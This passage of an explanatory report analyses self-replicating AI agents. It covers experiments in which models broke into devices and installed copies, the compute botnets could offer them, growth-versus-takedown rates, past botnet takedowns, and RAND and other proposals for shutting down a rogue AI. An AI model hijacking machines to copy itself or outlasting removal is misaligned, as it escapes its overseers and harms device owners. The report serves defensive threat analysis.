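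GLM-5.2, however, installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each imitation device instead of a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. An operator could have ended the spread at once by turning off that server, so the chain the researchers demonstrated still had the central off switch that Zhou and Freeman warn a real replicator would lack.

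Zhou and Freeman also deliberately made breaking in trivial. They treat the result as an upper limit on real-world success, and they did not test how human defenders would respond.

### How much computing two million boxes would provide

Criminals built the Kimwolf botnet by hijacking more than two million household devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If each group of 15 ran one copy of Gemma 4 26B, two million devices could support about 133,000 copies. Zhou and Freeman estimate their combined output at roughly that of 40 H100 GPUs.

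At the prices Air and colleagues give, anyone could rent 40 H100s for $2,400 to $3,840 a day. Each hijacked box would therefore contribute less than 0.2 cents' worth of computing a day. That estimate is high because the 15 test boxes shared a fast local network, while hijacked boxes would be scattered across many homes.

The copies might still be useful to an agent without money or an identity, since nobody would bill it or ask for its name. They could also work in parallel. By the same estimate, 133,000 copies would produce about 4.5 billion tokens a day, enough for 11 million emails of 300 words each. They would be much better suited to simple fraud repeated many times than to a single difficult problem, because each copy would produce only one word every few seconds.

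Slow processors also slow an agent's spread. Zhou and Freeman estimate that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new host, and Gemma 4 26B would take 71 to 150 hours. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of an agent's time even at the fastest rate. This figure makes the threat look more remote than it is, because each finished copy could help set up the next. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double within days.

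The delay comes mainly from the TV boxes. If producing text accounts for all of Gemma's set-up time, the job takes roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The home machine with three V100 cards, which runs a similar model at 100 tokens a second, would produce that much in 17 to 35 minutes. A real replicator could also run routine steps with ordinary code and use a model only when something unexpected happened, as Tom's Hardware suggests. For an agent that breaks into home devices, one poorly protected gaming PC would be far more useful than many TV boxes.

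### The forecast for the end of 2026

For now, the models that can reliably complete the whole sequence are too large for cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. They compared models on Epoch AI's capability index and projected that, at the historical rate of improvement, a model with about 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They think small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

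That had not clearly happened by early December, with a few weeks of the year left. La Nouvelle Tribune still reported it as a forecast in November. The forecast is also narrower than some headlines about it, because it concerns a score on general tests. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score and still lose track of what it was doing halfway through a long installation, especially if its developer had tuned it for the tests.

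On better hardware, small models have come further than the forecast might suggest. In Palisade's chain of three break-ins, Qwen3.6-27B worked without a larger model directing it, but each server had a data-centre processor that rents for a dollar or more an hour. Neither study demonstrated a small model doing the same on a $55 machine, where one wrong command can set it back by hours.

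## Can removal outpace copying?

An agent that reaches new machines still has to stay on them. Owners wipe infected computers, cloud companies close accounts and police seize servers, so the number of running copies depends on a race between copying and removal. Qu and colleagues write the condition for persistence as:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which each running copy starts new ones, and λ_takedown is the takedown rate, at which defenders find and remove copies. While the condition holds, the population grows even if defenders eventually remove every individual copy.

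### A slow replicator and a fast one

Suppose a slow replicator doubles in number every three days when nobody removes any copies, consistent with the doubling "within days" that Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices. Each copy then produces new ones at a rate of ln 2 / 3 = 0.231 a day, or one every 4.3 days on average. If copies last less than 4.3 days on average, each leaves fewer than one successor and the population shrinks. If they last ten days, the removal rate is 0.1 a day, so the population grows at a net rate of 0.131 a day and still doubles about every 5.3 days.

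Suppose a fast replicator tries to copy itself every 45 minutes and succeeds a third of the time, much like the best open-weight model in Palisade's tests. Each copy then makes a new one every 135 minutes on average, so the number of copies shrinks only if they last less than that on average. Software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines might remove them that quickly, but a security team that reads its alerts the next morning would be too slow.

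The average lifetime has to include the copies that nobody finds, because these can determine whether the population grows. Suppose defenders remove nine in ten copies of the slow replicator after a day on average but never find the rest. The population still doubles about every 24 days, because the hidden copies keep producing new ones. Even if defenders removed the copies they find instantly, the population would double every 30 days. Past a certain point, defenders therefore gain much more by finding unmonitored machines than by speeding up the easy removals.

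### Running out of machines

This model assumes that a copy can always find another suitable machine. As an outbreak grows, more of the machines it reaches already hold a copy or have received a patch. If only half of the suitable machines are still open to attack, a copy takes about twice as long to find one, so its copying rate halves. The slow replicator with a ten-day lifetime stops growing once fewer than 43 percent (0.1/0.231) of the suitable machines remain open.

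If owners delete the agent but leave the flaw, their machines become targets again, and the outbreak can settle at a steady level with about 57 percent of suitable machines infected. If they also fix the flaw, the supply of targets shrinks and the outbreak dies out. Other attackers can quickly retake cleaned machines, as has happened with botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that criminals control remotely. CyberWire (2025) reports that after the FBI freed nearly 95,000 devices from one botnet, a rival botnet called Aisuru captured more than a quarter of them.

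Palisade's public simulator leaves out this shortage of targets by assuming an unlimited supply of machines. It chains copies together using the copying times and success rates from the group's experiments. With Claude Opus 4.6's success rate, it produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

The figure follows if each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81 percent of the time. Each round then multiplies the population by 1.81, so sixteen rounds, or 12 hours, turn one copy into about 13,000. Because growth compounds, a success rate of one third would produce only about 100 copies in the same time.

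Palisade calls its result of 13,000 copies an upper limit, since its experiments used named and weakly defended targets. Another twelve hours at the same pace would produce about 170 million copies. Opus installed a Qwen model that needs two H100 chips, so these copies would occupy about 340 million H100s, far more than Nvidia has made. The simulation also applies Opus 4.6's success rate to every copy, although the Qwen agent was much worse at copying itself in the experiments. The 13,000 figure shows how fast growth could be in the first few hours on a network full of easy targets, but it can't be used to predict the size of an outbreak on the internet.

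### How long intruders stay undetected

Defenders can't remove a copy until they notice it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in the intrusions the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Intruders using Brickstorm, a hidden program that spies install on network equipment, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

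A simple rule connects these medians to the persistence condition. If a copy is equally likely to be caught on any day, the population shrinks only when defenders remove half of the copies within the time the population would otherwise take to double. For the slow replicator, that time is three days:

| Time in which defenders remove half of the copies | Average lifetime of a copy | Effect on the slow replicator |
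|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4 days | Halves every 1.5 days |
| 3 days | 4.3 days | Stays level |
| 7 days | 10 days | Doubles about every 5.3 days |
| 14 days (Mandiant's overall median) | 20 days | Doubles every 3.8 days |
| 122 days (Mandiant's median for espionage) | 176 days | Doubles every 3.1 days |

At Mandiant's overall median, removal barely slows even the slow replicator, although the table assumes that owners remove the intruder as soon as they notice it. Removal that takes days makes almost no difference to the fast replicator.

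Mandiant's figures are only a rough guide to replicating agents, however. A company that catches an intruder within minutes rarely hires outside investigators, so the median probably overstates the typical time to detection. The data also exclude undiscovered intrusions, which biases the median in the opposite direction. A replicating agent is more conspicuous than a spy trying to stay hidden, which should shorten its life on a well-monitored network, though few households would notice it.

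Organisations are getting somewhat better at detecting intruders on their own. They were the first to detect the activity in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024, but in nearly half the first warning still came from outside.

Attackers have sped up much more. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools in advance. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. The same advice would apply to teams defending against a replicator, since the first odd login may be their only warning before a new copy starts.

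Long delays also make the clean-up less thorough. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days. When they discover an agent that arrived a year ago, they have no record of how it got in, so they may remove it and leave the same route open for the next copy.

### What seizing a botnet achieves

Botnets are the closest thing to a population of replicating agents that police have had to remove. Most depend on command servers, which send instructions to the infected machines. Police usually try to seize these servers, or the web addresses that lead to them, because that is much faster than cleaning the infected machines one by one.

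Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was built to survive this approach. Its infected computers passed messages to one another in a peer-to-peer network, so it didn't rely on one central server. Hunton, a law firm, cites estimates of 500,000 to one million infected computers worldwide, about a quarter of them in the United States. In June 2014, authorities in more than ten countries worked together against it (Justice Department, 2014). Under a court order, investigators redirected the infected computers to a substitute server.

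In July the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers now communicated only with the substitute server, so the criminals could no longer control them. But internet providers and victims had cleaned just 31 percent of the infected machines in about six weeks. At that pace, an infection would last more than three months on average. The alleged administrator, a Russian, remained at large despite American charges and a $3 million reward. Within two months, a new strain appeared that used most of the same code but not the peer-to-peer design.

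The computers that nobody had cleaned did little further harm because their malware depended on commands that the criminals could no longer send. A self-hosted agent with its own model doesn't need such commands. If those machines had been running a weight-based replicator, more than two thirds of the copies would have kept working and copying themselves after police had seized every server they could find. For such an agent, the 31 percent figure is a better measure of a takedown's success than the criminals' near-total loss of control.

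Authorities have sometimes used a botnet's own command channel to remove malware from infected machines. In 2023 they took over the infrastructure of Qakbot, malware that criminals used for ransomware and fraud, and uninstalled it from victims' computers in the United States and abroad. In December 2023 a court issued a warrant against the KV-botnet, which ran on poorly maintained routers and firewalls. Lumen, a network company that watched the operation, infers in *KV-botnet* that the FBI sent the infected devices commands to remove the malware and strengthen their protection. The operators tried to move to new servers, which Lumen blocked in early January 2024.

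This method would work on agents only if their copies listened to a common channel that defenders could take over. An operator who wants to collect money or change the agents' goals has a reason to build such a channel. Defenders can also stop many harness-only copies at once by finding the machine that runs their model. If every copy has its own weights, goal and money, defenders have no equivalent way to stop many at once.

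### Kimwolf's repeated recoveries

Kimwolf, the botnet of hijacked television boxes, shows how much a botnet can recover when it can still find new devices to infect. It spread by reaching into home networks through residential proxies, services that let customers send their traffic through other people's internet connections. One of the largest, the Chinese company IPIDEA, advertised more than 100 million such connections in a single week. At least two thirds of the devices that the security firm Synthient examined on IPIDEA's network were Android machines that anyone could take over without a password.

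In October 2025, Lumen began blocking traffic on its network to Kimwolf's command servers. The botnet's operators restored service within hours. Lumen kept blocking new servers as they appeared, more than 550 in four months, including those of the related botnet Aisuru. In December, others twice took down the web addresses that Kimwolf used. After one takedown effort, Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, saw the botnet grow from almost nothing to two million infected systems in a couple of days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site.

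Brundage had more lasting success by closing the route into people's homes. On December 17 he warned IPIDEA and ten other proxy services about the weakness, and by the end of the month IPIDEA appeared to have fixed it. In terms of the persistence condition, the server takedowns raised the takedown rate for a few hours or days at a time, while the fix lowered the copying rate and kept it low. The fix also needed only a few companies to cooperate, whereas cleaning the boxes would have needed the help of two million owners.

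Police acted on a larger scale on March 19, 2026, about five months after researchers began tracking Kimwolf. American investigators seized US-registered web domains, virtual servers and other equipment belonging to Kimwolf and three rival botnets, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Police in Canada and Germany acted against the alleged operators at the same time. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. The department thanked 20 companies and research groups for their help, which suggests that evidence about botnets is spread across many organisations.

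Two months later, in May, police in Ontario arrested a 23-year-old suspect on an American extradition warrant, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). Investigators had linked him to Kimwolf through internet addresses, payment records and messages, and he had done little to keep his criminal accounts separate from his real name. KrebsOnSecurity had already named him in February.

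A version designed to survive such seizures was running before the March operation. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, found it on February 3. It looks up its command servers in a directory stored on the Ethereum blockchain, so no domain company can cut it off on a court's orders. Unit 42 traced a group of its servers to Saint Petersburg and says the developers were responding to the December takedowns. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August that it was unclear whether the original operators or somebody else had made the new version. By then Canada had extradited the suspect to the United States.

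Borders slowed the police operation against Kimwolf at several points, even though the suspect was in a country that extradites people to the United States. American warrants applied to American domains, the arrest required Canadian police and a treaty, and neither worked against a server in Russia. Infected devices were also concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, where owners may never hear of a warning published in English. Palisade found that its agent, by contrast, moved between countries as easily as between machines in one region.

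Still, an AI replicator would probably recover more slowly than Kimwolf on the same hardware. Kimwolf's malware is a small program that installs almost immediately, while a language model can take days to set itself up on a television box. An operator could get much of Kimwolf's speed by using ordinary malware to spread and running a model only on the better machines.

### Measures that would hit everyone

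If removing the AI machine by machine fails, a government might consider disabling all the machines at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American think tank RAND, examines three such options. It assumes an AI that has spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe soon, and considers measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone. Michael Vermeer told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of the options was reliable and that all would cause severe collateral damage.

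**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. To reach copies worldwide, a government would have to set off many such weapons, some of them above countries that might take the explosion for an attack and retaliate. The effect on any given computer is uncertain, and copies on shielded machines or unplugged disks could survive even if the pulses disabled hospitals and water pumps.

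Vermeer doubts anyone could shut down the entire internet, because it has no central switch and so many cables and alternative routes. Even a complete shutdown would only bring copying between networks close to zero. Copies with their own weights would keep running on their machines and could resume spreading when the connection returned. Defenders would also lose the network they use to distribute patches and coordinate the clean-up.

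A government could release a specialised AI to find the rogue one and remove it, or to compete with it for computing power. This would do less immediate damage than the other two measures, but nobody knows whether it would work. To clean machines around the world without their owners' help, the program would have to break into them and copy itself, so its makers could lose control of it too.

No government would seriously consider the first two against a few thousand copies of a small model committing invoice fraud. They matter mainly as a check on the assumption that somebody could always shut an agent down if things got bad enough. The available ways to shut down a widely copied agent would also shut down nearly everything else.

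### Finding out who is behind an attack

A government would need to know what it was fighting before choosing a response. RAND tested this in a crisis exercise that it ran four times. Participants played senior American national security officials who had to advise the president on how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants' recommendations depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for an attack. They favoured incompatible responses to attacks by China, terrorists and an AI acting alone. A threat of retaliation may restrain a government but is useless against software with no owner, and an offer to share technical data with Beijing would make little sense if Beijing had launched the attack. The participants therefore wanted a way to attribute an attack quickly.

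Finding who is behind an open-weight agent would be especially hard. An investigator who recovers the weights may be able to tell which public model they came from, but millions of people could have downloaded the same file. A Chinese model on a Russian server would be weak evidence against either country. The Kimwolf investigators could follow a person's accounts and payments, but an agent that has been running alone for months may leave only accounts and payments of its own. The operator who started it may also have lost control of it, so finding that person would not show who controls it now.

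Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario supposed. They thought the missing pieces were rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can withstand disruption, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. An exercise like this can show what informed people would want in a crisis, but not whether those measures would work.

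### Preparing a shutdown in advance

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes such a plan. It distinguishes accidents, in which systems interact in ways nobody can oversee, from incidents in which an AI actively resists control. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that operators install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way after a sharp fall, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit-breakers for AI now without much political difficulty.

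An AI that resists would adapt to any fixed cut-off, so the paper proposes a graduated response, in which officials would have to authorise each step:

| Severity | Measures against an AI that resists control |
|---|---|
| Lowest | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
| Middle | Shutting down parts of networks, denying the AI computing power, an international response |
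| Highest | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, at catastrophic cost |

At every level, defenders would contain the AI, eliminate the threat, and only then restore service. The order matters because dormant copies on scattered devices could restart when the restrictions ended. The same weakness would undermine an internet shutdown, and it has appeared on a smaller scale in botnets, when cleaned devices were infected again.

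Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make shutdowns less harmful, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power, which would make officials more willing to order them. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for ordinary incidents too. A hospital that can work for two days without its network can disconnect a server as soon as it suspects an infection, while one that can't will wait for proof. If the server holds a copy of the slow replicator, a two-day delay uses up nearly half of the 4.3 days available.

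Some preparations for removing copies take years. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments should start tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because waiting will make it harder. In one plan they examine, "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders act only after substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then build a system to monitor computing power worldwide. A government that had not already located the chips would have to do so while copies were still spreading.

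Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover how to detect an incident or verify what is happening, although the paper calls both steps crucial. A footnote suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect. That is more likely to be true of an AI that attacks the power grid than of a replicator in its first week, when a few dozen copies are running on neglected machines and would still be easy to remove.
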